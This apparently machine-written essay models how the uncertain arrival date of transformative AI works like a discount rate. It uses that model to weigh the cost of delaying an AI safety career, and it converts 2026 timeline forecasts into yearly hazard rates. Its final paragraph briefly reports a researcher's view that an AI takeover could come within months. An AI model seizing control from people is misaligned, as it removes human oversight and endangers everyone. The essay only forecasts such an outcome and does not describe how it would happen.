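# How the timing of AI safety work affects its value when the chance of transformative AI changes over time

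## The question and the idea of a hazard rate

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI have to decide when to work on the problem as well as what to work on. A graduate with an offer from a safety research group could start this year or train for a year first. If she trains, she loses a year of output but produces more in every year after that. Which option is better depends on how many years remain before AI transforms the world, which nobody knows. Economists and statisticians developed most of the tools for this kind of choice long before anyone applied them to AI.

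The obvious method is to pick a best-guess date for the arrival of transformative AI and count the working years before it. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay on career planning, gives the example of someone choosing between going straight into a policy job and first taking a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year. Suppose the median arrival date is the end of 2033. Without the degree, the person gets seven working years. With it, they get five, each worth 1.4, which also makes seven. When the essay replaces the single date with a spread of dates, the degree becomes the slightly better choice.

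The difference is small in that case, but the first method wrongly gives no value to work done after 2033, even though a 2033 median leaves a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives later. It also treats work done in 2032 as certain to come in time, though there is nearly a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived before then.

### Terms

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant it to include systems that lack many human abilities. AI that could do a scientist's whole job would qualify, and so might AI that transformed only surveillance or weapons. Transformative AI matters for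 planning because earlier plans largely stop producing benefits once it arrives.

Safety labour is work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) or on AI governance (laws, institutions and company rules). Direct work, such as testing a model for deception or drafting a reporting rule, tackles the problem itself. Training makes one person better at such work later. Field-building produces more or better safety workers, for example through a course that brings in new researchers.

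### Hazard, survival and the median

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance that transformative AI arrives in year t, given that it has not arrived before. Statisticians use the same quantity for deaths, and Rodríguez also mentions first marriages and job changes in the Princeton lecture notes *Survival Models*.

The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of year t. To reach that point without it, the world has to get through every year up to t, so the yearly chances multiply:

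S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The arrival density, f(t), is the chance, judged from today, that transformative AI arrives in year t. It equals S(t − 1) × h(t), the chance that it has not arrived by the end of year t − 1 multiplied by the chance that it then arrives in year t. The median arrival date is when S(t) falls to one half.

With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the numbers run as follows.

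| Year | Hazard, h(t) | Chance that arrival falls in this year, f(t) | Chance of no arrival by the end of the year, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 4.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 4.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.1% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 5% | 3.2% | 59.9% |
| 13 | 5% | 2.7% | 51.3% |
| 14 | 5% | 2.6% | 48.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.9% | 35.8% |
| 30 | 5% | 1.1% | 21.5% |

The hazard stays at 5% while the density shrinks, because arrival in year 20 requires nineteen years without it first. Survival falls below one half during year 14, and the exact median is log 0.5 / log 0.95, or about 13.5 years. The mean wait is about 20 years, since the mean under a constant hazard is roughly one divided by the hazard. The most likely single year is the first. Someone with these beliefs could therefore answer "when do you expect it?" with next year, 13.5 years or 20 years, depending on whether they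 gave the mode, the median or the mean.

Most forecasts come as medians, so it helps to be able to convert them. If the median is M years away and the hazard is constant, then

h = 1 − 0.5^(1/M)

A 50% chance of transformative AI within 20 years corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 3.4% a year. If the 50% chance is within 10 years, the rate is about 6.7%, and if it is within 5 years, about 12.9%. Dividing 69 by the median number of years gives a slightly high estimate of the annual percentage. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and a 10% chance corresponds to a constant hazard rate of about 0.5% a year.

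The conversion adds information that is not in the median. A constant hazard of 3.4% a year gives a 16% chance of arrival within five years. A hazard of 1% a year for ten years, followed by about 5.8% a year for the next ten, has the same 20-year median but gives only a 5% chance of arrival within five years. Two people who agree on the median can therefore differ by a factor of three on the chance of arrival in the next five years, the period that matters most to someone deciding whether to train first.

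If the hazard is constant but unknown, the estimate of it falls as years pass without transformative AI. Tom Davidson's 2021 model of AI timelines, as outlined by the research organisation Epoch AI, treats each calendar year as one trial at building artificial general intelligence, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Suppose someone thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year. Her hazard for the first year is 6%. If ten years pass without arrival, it drops to about 4.4%, and after twenty years it is about 3.2%. Her estimate falls because each year without arrival makes the 2% figure more likely, although the true yearly chance has not changed. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a paper that reviews the theory of waiting for rewards, gives the general result. A known constant hazard makes the value of a future reward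 fall exponentially with delay, while an average over several possible hazards makes it fall steeply at first and then more slowly, along a curve close to a hyperbola.

A constant hazard also implies that transformative AI arrives eventually. Someone who thinks it may never arrive needs a hazard that falls towards zero, so that S(t) levels off above zero. As Rodríguez notes for people who never marry, the mean wait is then undefined, but the hazard and survival probability are still defined, and so is the median if the probability that transformative AI ever arrives is at least 50%.

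### Why a random deadline acts like a discount rate

Suppose that work counts only if the worker does it before transformative AI arrives. A person produces one unit of useful work a year for three years, under a 5% annual hazard, and a year's work counts only if the year ends without arrival. We can find the expected total by weighting the work that counts under each possible arrival date by the probability of that date. Arrival in year 1 (5%) leaves her with nothing, arrival in year 2 (4.75%) with one unit, arrival in year 3 (4.51%) with two, and any later date (85.74%) with all three, so the expected total is 2.71 units. We can also multiply each year's work by the chance that it counts and add the results, which gives 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.8574 = 2.71.

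The two sums agree for any hazard and any pattern of output. An uncertain deadline therefore affects a plan in the same way as a schedule of weights, S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on. Under a constant hazard, each weight is smaller than the one before it by the same percentage, as with a constant discount rate.

Economists know this result from the study of human lifetimes. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, considered a consumer who does not know when he will die. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, restates the derivation. The value of a life that ends at age T is the sum of the value enjoyed up to T. Averaging over all possible values of T gives the sum of the value at each age times the probability of being alive at that age. The consumer's discount rate is then the hazard rate of death plus whatever preference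 he has for enjoying things sooner. If he has no such preference, he discounts the future at the hazard rate alone.

So the graduate can care equally about every year and still give less weight to work planned for 2040 than to work planned for next year. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may discount the future merely because it is later. Greaves surveys the arguments in *Discounting for climate change* and notes that a person who discounts future benefits but not past ones can foresee regretting a choice later despite learning nothing new. Hazard-based weights do not have this problem. If the graduate reaches 2040 and transformative AI has not arrived, she will give work in 2040 full weight because she has learned that it did not arrive sooner. If she knew today that it would arrive in 2050, she would give work in 2045 the same weight as work next year, whereas someone who discounts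 later years merely for being later would still give 2045 less.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends this sort of discounting under two conditions. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it a "probabilistic discount rate". The event has to come from outside the model, and once it has happened, what follows must have the same value whichever option the decision-maker chose. The first condition holds well enough for a single researcher, whose career will hardly affect when transformative AI arrives, but it fails for a campaign to slow AI development, which is meant to change the hazard rate.

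The second condition needs more care when applied to transformative AI. Mintz-Woo generalises from human extinction, which wipes out the benefits of a policy. The arrival of transformative AI has nearly the opposite effect on safety work, because that is when good alignment research is supposed to bring its benefits. Arrival wipes out the value of work that people had planned but not yet done. The condition therefore has to be that the unfinished part of a career would have made no difference.

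Bommier challenges a further assumption, that the values of different years simply add up. In his alternative model, each extra unit is worth less when the lifetime total is already high, so the consumer discounts the future by more than the hazard rate. The same would hold for safety work with diminishing returns. Each unit of work will matter a great deal if transformative AI comes early, when little has been done, and less if it comes late. Early work counts in both cases, so it deserves more weight than the survival weights give it. Adding up is a fair approximation for one person, whose work is too small a share of the total to cause noticeable diminishing returns, but a poor one for a plan covering the whole field.

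### The assumption that only work before arrival counts

Assuming that work has no value after arrival is a simplification that makes the calculation easier. *Timelines to what?* argues that some of the most important decisions will come after the usual milestones, which would leave later work with some value. If work done after arrival keeps a fraction q of its value, the weight on year t becomes S(t) + q × (1 − S(t)). With a 5% hazard and q = 0.25, work in year 20 has a weight of 52%, compared with 36% when q = 0. A higher q weakens the case for hurrying, which disappears at q = 1.

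Delays between doing the work and using it have the opposite effect. A company may take two years to build a research result into its systems, so work finished a month before transformative AI arrives is too late. The right weight for work done in year t is then S(t + 2). Under a constant 5% hazard, the delay lowers the value of every year's work by the same 10%, so the comparison between starting now and starting later does not change. Under a rising hazard, work done in later years loses more of its value, so the case for starting early is stronger for slow-acting work.

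I would not put much trust in any particular value of q.

No one can measure q in advance. The strict assumption that q = 0 overstates how much is lost by waiting, but at least this bias is obvious.

### An hour of work and a whole career

"Is it better to work now or later?" can mean either "how much is an hour of work at date t worth?" or "how much value is lost by postponing a whole career?"

The value of an hour of work is the survival probability multiplied by what the hour would achieve if it came in time. If what an hour achieves never changed, a hazard rate of 5% a year would make an hour ten years from now worth about 60% of an hour today. But it does change, and Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives reasons why later work could achieve more or less. Later work is better aimed because people can see a threat more clearly when it is close.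 For example, a researcher who spends ten years on one approach to safe AI may find that policy mattered more. But training and field-building do more good the earlier they happen, and some research has stages that must be done in order. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, and that work to expand or redirect the field was worth ten times as much.

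When he wrote, the expert surveys he cited put the median for roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. That corresponds to a constant hazard of 2% to 2.7% a year, at which an hour of work loses only 18% to 24% of its value if it is delayed by ten years. With a ten-year median, it loses half. His reasons still apply, but there is less time to act on them as the median gets closer.

Postponing a career differs from postponing an hour of work because it delays every year of the career. Suppose the graduate's output starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 20% a year with experience, and suppose transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years. If she starts now, she produces about 26 units before it arrives. If she idles for a year and then starts the same career, she has time for only its first nine years. She loses the 5.2 units she would have produced in her tenth year, which is 20% of the total,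 rather than the 1 unit, or 4%, that she produces as a novice.

That percentage is her delay cost, the share of her career's expected value that she would lose by starting the same career one year later. It can be large even when an hour of her work today is worth very little, so the low value of novice work is no evidence that she would lose little by waiting.

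## What a one-year delay costs under constant and changing hazards

The novice who knew that transformative AI would arrive in exactly ten years lost 20% of her career's output by starting a year late. Real people don't know the date, so they need to estimate the loss when AI could arrive in any year. Two people publicly worked on this estimate in the summer of 2022, and over three days their answer went from 10–20% to 6.6% and then to 8%. One formula explains all three figures, including why the loss rose from 6.6% to 8% even though the median arrival date was later.

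### The exchange between Levin and Todd

tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, argued that many young people in the effective altruism movement should spend at least a few months trying technical alignment research. The writer was Trevor Levin, who was himself planning a career in governance. He withdrew the recommendation in May 2023, because policy work had come to look more tractable to him and alignment research less so. His estimate of the cost of delay does not depend on that recommendation.

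In a footnote, Levin estimated that delaying a policy career by one year reduces its lifetime impact by 10–20%. He assumed roughly 20 years until transformative AI and about four promotions, each of which roughly triples a person's impact. He did not show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed by dividing the 20 years into five levels of four years each, with yearly output of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units, for a total of 484. Someone who starts a year late spends three years at the top level instead of four and loses 81 units, or 17%. If promotions come every five years, the fourth arrives only as the 20 years end, and the loss is 13.5%. If output instead grows smoothly from 1 to 81 units over the 20 years, about 25% a year, the loss is 20%.

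Levin added that careers in technical research might be less back-loaded, which would lower the figure. On his assumptions, someone whose output never changed would lose only one year in 20, or 5%.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied that the model works only for someone who is certain that AI will arrive in 20 years. For most people, 20 years is a median estimate, which leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later, in the half of their career when their output is highest. Todd suggested using a fixed chance of arrival each year instead, about 3.5% for a 20-year median or 6.5% for a 10-year one. He then tried 5% a year, with output growing by 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level, and found that a one-year delay reduced impact by 6.6%. A year spent on training or exploring would therefore make up for the delay if it raised later impact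 by about 7%, which he thought "might be pretty achievable".

The 7% is slightly higher than the 6.6% because the gain applies only to what is left of the career after the delay. If the delay loses a fraction d of the career, the break-even gain is d / (1 − d), which is 7.1% for a 6.6% loss. The difference grows with the loss, so a delay that loses 20% needs a gain of 25%.

Levin accepted the criticism. He had noticed the same flaw and tried to fix it with a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers, but the results made no sense and he gave up. But he objected to the flat 5%. He thought the risk was low for the next decade or so and would rise in the 2030s, which he took to be the conventional view. If so, a flat 5% discounts work done before the 2030s too heavily. He was choosing between spending a year building the AI safety community and starting in policy at once. He thought the flat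 rate undervalued community-building, since community-building in 2022 would produce alignment research a few years later.

Todd agreed that this could matter and changed the hazard in his spreadsheet to 2% for ten years and 7% after that, which raised the loss from a one-year delay to 8%. He also noted that field-building may need its own discount rate, since its value depends on how the field would have grown anyway.

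A one-year delay loses more value under Todd's second set of hazards, 2% followed by 7%, than under a constant 5%, even though the second set puts transformative AI later. Its median is 16.8 years, compared with 13.5 for the constant 5%. The reason is easiest to see from the general formula.

### The delay-cost rule

Let p(k) be a person's output in her kth year of experience, and suppose she plans to work from year 1 to year N. If she starts now, the expected value of her career is

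V = p(1) × S(1) + p(2) × S(2) + … + p(N) × S(N)

Suppose instead that she idles for a year, starts the same career in year 2 and retires on the original date. Her first year of experience now falls in year 2, her second in year 3, and so on. Her Nth year of experience never happens. The expected value becomes

p(1) × S(2) + p(2) × S(3) + … + p(N − 1) × S(N)

Because S(k + 1) = S(k) × (1 − h(k + 1)), delaying a year's output from year k to year k + 1 reduces its expected value by a fraction h(k + 1). The exception is the final year's output, which loses all of its expected value.

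Now write w(k) for the share of the career's expected value that comes from the kth year, which is p(k) × S(k) / V. The delay cost is

D = w(1) × h(2) + w(2) × h(3) + … + w(N − 1) × h(N) + w(N)

The fraction of a career's value lost to a one-year delay is the final year's share of that value plus the average hazard, with each year's hazard weighted by how much of the value is at stake that year.

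A three-year career is short enough to check by hand. Suppose output is 1, 2 and 4 units in successive years and the annual hazard is 5%. Starting now gives 0.95 + 1.81 + 3.43 = 6.18 units. Starting a year late gives 0.90 + 1.71 = 2.62 units, a loss of 58%. The final year supplies 55% of the original value and the other years supply 45%. The rule adds 5% of that 45%, or about 2%, to the 55% and again gives 58%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the missing final year. In a 40-year career, the final year adds little value, partly because under a 5% hazard the world has only a 13% chance of reaching it without transformative AI.

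If the hazard is constant and the person never retires, the final term disappears and every h in the sum is the same. A one-year delay then loses a share of the career's expected value equal to the hazard rate. As long as the career's total value is finite, this holds however productivity changes over the career, because the delay multiplies every year's expected output by the same factor, 1 − h. Under a 5% hazard, someone who never improves and someone whose output rises a hundredfold over 20 years and then levels off both lose 5%.

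Under a constant hazard, a fixed retirement date raises the loss slightly, from h to h + (1 − h) × w(N). If she makes up the lost year by retiring a year later, the loss is h again.

Levin's estimate also fits the rule. He treated the next 20 years as free of risk and gave no value to anything after them. The hazards before the deadline are therefore zero, and a one-year delay loses only the final year's share. A known arrival date works just like a compulsory retirement date that falls when the person is most productive, which makes the loss particularly large.

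### Recomputing the figures

The calculation below reconstructs Todd's. It uses his growth rate, peak and hazards, and adds the assumption of a 40-year career with a fixed retirement date. Output starts at 1 unit in the first year, grows 30% a year to just over 86 in the eighteenth, and stays at the peak of 100 from the nineteenth year to the fortieth.

Under a constant 5% hazard, the career has an expected value of 687 units, where one unit is a novice's yearly output. A one-year delay reduces this by 47 units, or 6.8%. Todd reported 6.6%, which the reconstruction would roughly match if the career lasted 41 or 42 years. With a hazard of 2% for ten years and 7% afterwards, the reconstructed loss is 8.0%, the same as Todd's figure.

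The table adds two hazards that Todd did not try. One is a constant hazard of about 4% a year, chosen to have the same 16.8-year median as his rising hazard. The other reverses his rising hazard, with 7% a year for ten years and 2% a year after that. The parts do not always add up to the total because of rounding.

| Hazard per year | Median arrival | Part from average hazard | Part from final year | Delay cost |
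|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 13.5 years | 4.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| 2% for ten years, then 7% | 16.8 years | 6.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Constant 4.05% | 16.8 years | 4.0% | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| 7% for ten years, then 2% | 9.6 years | 2.1% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The earliest median goes with the cheapest delay. Two hazards with the same median differ by nearly two percentage points.

This happens because most of the career's value comes late. Under Todd's rising hazard, the first ten years supply only about 5% of its expected value, and the 22 years at peak output supply 69%. A one-year delay exposes each piece of work to one more year of risk, and for nearly all of the work that extra year falls after the first decade, when the hazard is 7%. The first decade's lower hazard therefore has little effect on the loss from delay. If the hazard is instead 7% in the first decade and 2% later, most of the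 value comes in years with a 2% hazard. The dangerous decade makes her much less likely to reach those years, but it lowers the value of the delayed career and the prompt one by almost the same proportion, so it has little effect on the comparison.

The median arrival date depends on how quickly the cumulative probability of arrival reaches one half, and the hazard in the first decade strongly affects this. If the hazard is low for a decade and then high, the median is late, but a one-year delay loses much of the work's value.

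If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear for someone whose productivity is constant. For someone who produces one unit a year for 40 years, a one-year delay loses 5.7% of expected value under the constant 5% hazard and 5.3% under 2% followed by 7%. The hazard with the later median now gives the smaller loss, as one would expect. The constant 4.05% hazard gives a loss of 5.0%. Reversing the order to 7% and then 2% also gives 5.3%, so for this person it hardly matters whether the high-hazard years come early or late.

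In the flat case, the prompt career covers years 1 to 40 and the delayed one covers years 2 to 40, with equal output in each year, so they differ only in year 1. The delay cost is therefore S(1) divided by the expected number of working years that count, which is 16.6 under the constant 5% hazard and 18.6 under Todd's rising hazard.

### Why Levin's estimate was so much higher

In his reply to Levin, Todd used a different productivity profile, a shorter median and a spread of arrival dates instead of a single one. Changing these one at a time shows which of them lowered the figure.

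Suppose the person in Levin's model stays at the top of his five levels until she retires after 40 years, and a constant hazard of 3.4% replaces the fixed arrival date, which preserves his 20-year median. The loss from a one-year delay then falls from 17% to 5.7%. Todd's productivity profile also gives 5.7% with the same hazard, so the change of profile made almost no difference. The shorter median increased the loss slightly. The whole reduction came from allowing for arrival before or after year 20.

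This makes it less important to know exactly how fast people improve. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd said that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government position might be able to help 10 or even 100 times more than a new graduate. Growth of 30% a year multiplies output by about 14 in ten years, near the bottom of that range. If output instead reached 100 times its starting level in ten years and stayed there, the loss from a one-year delay under a constant 5% hazard would be 6.2% rather than 6.8%.

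But a constant hazard may err in the other direction, because it makes next year the most likely single year of arrival, which many people with a 20-year median do not believe. Suppose someone thinks there is no chance of transformative AI for 15 years and a 13% chance each year after that. Her median is still 20 years, but with Levin's levels her delay cost is 11%, inside the range he gave. I think the fairest reading of his footnote is that the figure is reasonable for someone who is fairly confident about when AI will arrive, and much too high for someone who isn't.

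A horizon of five to ten years can give a delay cost close to Levin's 2022 range, although Levin reached that range from a 20-year date. In Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Todd advised people to plan over five or ten years. He said that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive recovers the lost time after roughly four or five years. This holds if output is flat, since five years at 1.2 units equal six years at 1, and it implies a delay cost of one year in six, or 17%. A constant hazard with an average wait of five to ten years is 10–20% a year, so the delay cost is at least 10–20%.

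### A shortcut that uses survival alone

A quicker method skips the productivity profile. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by an adviser at Todd's charity, uses estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If work after arrival were useless, which the adviser thought very unlikely, a six-year delay would leave a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. The delay would then be worth it if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

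The shortcut is exact when the hazard is constant and there is no retirement, because a delay of n years then multiplies the total value by S(n). If the hazard changes, the shortcut uses the risk in the wrong years. For a one-year delay, it counts only the hazard in year 1. When the hazard starts at 2% and later rises to 7%, the shortcut gives a loss of 2%, but the full calculation gives 8.0%. When the hazard starts at 7% and later falls to 2%, the shortcut gives 7% and the full calculation gives 5.0%.

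The Metaculus estimates imply a hazard that falls from about 12% a year in the first six years to about 6% a year from then until 2050, given the 11% chance they left for arrival after 2050. If the 6% continues and the person has Todd's productivity profile and a 40-year career, the six-year delay leaves about 61% of the value rather than 45%, so it needs to multiply her output by 1.6 rather than 2.2 to break even. The adviser doubted that anyone should take the Metaculus numbers literally, and also pointed out that PhD students produce research, so six years of study are not six years of delay. Both points matter more than the error in the shortcut, but that error is large enough to change a close decision. Its direction depends on whether the hazard is rising or falling.

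### The value of work at a given date

Todd's 8% figure was for postponing a career, whereas Levin objected, correctly, to the value that a flat hazard gives to work done in the next few years. Research done in year 5 keeps 90% of its value under a 2% hazard and 77% under a 5% hazard. The table shows the share of its value that work keeps at various dates.

| Work done in | Constant 5% | 2% for ten years, then 7% | Constant 4.05% |
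|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Year 5 | 77% | 90% | 81% |
| Year 10 | 60% | 82% | 66% |
| Year 20 | 36% | 40% | 44% |
| Year 30 | 21% | 19% | 29% |

Compared with a constant 5% hazard, the rising hazard makes work more valuable in each of the first 24 years and less valuable after that. Using a constant 4.05% hazard, which matches the medians, still undervalues work in year 5 by about a tenth.

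When the hazard rises over time, no single discount rate can correctly value both near-term work and a postponed career. A constant hazard would have to be about 6.7% a year to reproduce the 8.0% loss from the delay, and research in year 5 would then keep 71% of its value instead of 90%. Single rates are still common. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* models people who leave their jobs to look for work in AI safety, and it uses one constant discount rate, which readers can set from a personal horizon such as the date they expect artificial general intelligence. A single rate is convenient and may be good enough for a sabbatical of a year or two, but it would mislead someone who also applied it to the 30 years afterward.

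Levin also concluded that assuming a constant hazard biases the choice between community-building and policy in favour of policy. This is harder to defend, because a rising hazard makes the research produced by a year of community-building more likely to come in time, but also increases the loss from postponing the policy career. In the reconstruction, that loss rises by 21%, from 47 units of novice output under a constant 5% hazard to 56 units under 2% followed by 7%, while the value of research in year 5 rises by only 17%. If all the benefits of community-building came in year 5, the correction would therefore make it slightly less attractive relative to policy.

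The correction raises the value of research done in year 10 by 36%, and by more than 21% for research done at any time from year 7 to year 15. The work of a recruit who researched steadily from year 5 to year 40 would gain only 13%, because much of it would fall in the years of high risk.

Levin's conclusion is better supported when the rising hazard is compared with a constant hazard that has the same median. Switching from the constant hazard to the rising one increases the loss from postponing the career by 4%, from 54 units to 56, and increases the value of research done in year 5 by 11%. The switch therefore favors community-building if the research it leads to arrives between year 3 and year 15. Whether the constant hazard was biased against Levin's plan depends on which constant hazard he would otherwise have used and how soon the people he recruited would do most of their work.

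### Whether a detour gives up the last year or the first

Levin's footnote supports his argument that community-building is harder to break even on than people sometimes assume. They reason that someone who spends 5% of a career on it needs to produce only 0.05 of a person as good as herself. But impact varies enormously between people, so even three recruits might not add up to 0.05 of a very effective person. Levin also suggested that a year of community-building now gives up the last year of a person's impact, not the first, and the last year may be worth far more.

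The mathematics behind his suggestion applies to any rising curve shifted in time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord works it out for the value of human civilisation, supposing that all progress comes slightly earlier while the end date stays fixed. The shifted curve skips a slice at the present level and gains a slice at the final level, and everything between them is the same. The gain is therefore about (final level − present level) × the size of the shift, whatever shape the curve has in the middle. A delay instead adds a slice at the present level and removes one at the final level.

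Applied to a career, this gives Levin's result with one correction. The person loses her last year of work, but whatever she produces during the detour year offsets that loss. Her net loss is the full value of the last year if she idles during the detour, or that value minus the value of her recruiting if she spends it recruiting people.

The result holds only if the end date is fixed. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) treats this as the central issue for civilisation, because the catastrophe that ends it might be caused by progress itself. If the end moves with the curve, no gain in the final slice offsets the loss of the first. For a single career, the arrival of transformative AI is close to fixed, since one person has almost no influence on it. A retirement date can move, though, so someone willing to work until 68 instead of 67 can recover her last year if AI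 has not arrived by then.

When the arrival date is uncertain, she loses the last full year before arrival, or the year before retirement if arrival comes later. Her expected loss is therefore an average over the possible years, which the delay-cost rule already includes. Year k is her last full year if arrival comes in year k + 1, which has probability S(k) × h(k + 1). Multiplying this probability by her output in year k and summing over all years, including the final year before retirement, gives V × D, the expected value she loses by delaying.

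Levin was right that a one-year delay removes the last year of the career, and Todd's figure is the expected value of that year. On Levin's assumptions, the last year is always at peak output and is worth 81 times the first. On Todd's, it may be at peak output or near the bottom, and the average is 47 times a novice's output. Losing the first year instead would remove only 0.14% of the career's expected value.

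Levin wrote that the bar for recruiting "could be a lot higher" than 0.05 of an equally effective person. It is about 0.07 under a constant 5% hazard and 0.08 under Todd's rising hazard, so it looks lower than he feared. But a recruit who starts several years from now counts for less than one person, because her career is delayed too.

All this assumes that the detour teaches the person nothing useful for her later career. If a year of community-building taught her as much about policy as a year in a policy job, she would start the second year where she would have been anyway and lose only her first year's output. The delay cost would then be 0.14% instead of 6.8%. If it taught her half as much, the cost would be about 3.4%. Waiting also doesn't deprive her of growth that does not depend on her own experience. Better AI tools, for example, will arrive whether or not she has started.

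The main thing to estimate is how much experience a detour preserves, and this varies too much between detours for a general figure. For example, someone who organises a course on AI governance will meet policy people and read their work, while someone who spends the year managing event bookings may learn little that a ministry or think tank would value.

Military service offers some evidence on detours unrelated to the later job. Imbens and van der Klaauw (1995), in *Evaluating the Cost of Conscription in The Netherlands*, compared the later earnings of men who had and had not served. Because the two groups may differ in other ways, the study relied on policy changes that had altered the share of men entering the army. About ten years after service, former conscripts earned on average 5% less. If they had lost only the time they spent in uniform, the gap should have closed by then. A lasting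 5% gap is consistent with the men still being about a year behind on an earnings path that rises by 5% a year.

That only weakly supports Levin's view that a detour can postpone everything after it, because earnings are a poor measure of impact and service may have lowered the men's pay in other ways, such as by interrupting their education. A person who chooses a detour in her own field should also keep more of her experience than a conscript did.

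Postponing the detour reduces the loss only slightly. Suppose she works in policy for ten years, spends the eleventh on community-building, and then resumes policy work where she left off. Judged from today, under a constant 5% hazard, this lowers her career's expected value by 6.6%, compared with 6.8% if she takes the detour now. Under Todd's rising hazard, the figures are 7.9% and 8.0%. The losses are similar because she loses her last year of policy work either way, and when that year is valuable, it usually comes more than ten years from now. The better date for the detour therefore depends almost entirely on when community-building would achieve more.

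## What current forecasts imply about the shape of the hazard

The hazards that Todd tried in 2022, 2% and then 7%, were guesses. Someone deciding today whether to train first needs yearly hazards based on current forecasts, and forecasters seldom publish them. They usually give a median, a few percentiles or the chance of arrival by some date, but simple arithmetic converts any of these into yearly hazards.

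### From a forecast to yearly hazards

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In March 2026 Toby Ord divided this forecast by US presidential term. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the term after that and 24% for all later dates.

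These are chances as judged from March 2026. To turn them into hazards, divide each by the chance that the AI has not arrived when the term begins. That chance is 72% for the second term, so the chance of arrival during it, given no earlier arrival, is 35/72, or 49%. For the third term it is 13/37, or 35%. The next step spreads each figure over the years of its term. If survival falls from S(a) to S(b) over n years, the constant yearly hazard that produces the fall is

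h = 1 − (S(b) / S(a))^(1/n)

The current term had just under three years left, which gives about 11% a year. The next two terms last four years each and give about 15% and 10% a year.

The unadjusted chances fall by nearly two thirds between the second term and the third, while the hazard falls by only one third. Most of the drop in the unadjusted chances comes from the likelihood that the AI will already have arrived by 2033. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033, the chance that it arrives in the third term is still about one in three. After that the hazard falls further. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, so the chance that the AI has not yet arrived goes from 24% in January 2037 to no less than 10% at the end of 2050, and the hazard in between averages at most 6% a year.

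The hazard implied by Ord's own forecast also rises and then falls, but at a lower level. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, which he repeated in July 2026, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. These figures imply a hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 5.7% for the next two and 6.5% from then until 2038. Over the nearly 90 years from 2038 to the end of his interval, the hazard averages 1.8% a year, but it is probably higher than that in the 2040s and lower later.

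### Forecasts from the second half of 2026

Kokotajlo's figures have changed a lot since March. Readers of the August update from his group, the AI Futures Project, quoted him as giving a 23% chance of the same event by the end of 2027, with a median of November 2028. These figures imply a hazard of about 17% a year until the end of 2027, and about 39% a year over the following ten and a half months, as the cumulative probability rises from 23% to 50%.

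In the autumn METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that they also give a 35–65% chance that AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. These chances imply a hazard of 31% to 60% a year.

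Kokotajlo's 11% for the current presidential term is out of date, since even the lowest forecast in his group is now nearly three times as high. His 15% and 10% for later terms are also out of date, because they came from a forecast with a median of 2030.

The new figures assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The AI Futures Project said in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects a slowdown has to adjust them. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out arrival before 2028, the 35–65% chance of arrival by then falls to 28–52%, and the hazard falls to about 25–48% a year.

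Other people have also changed their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics. Christiano's remark is about what could happen, so we can't convert it into a hazard without a probability.

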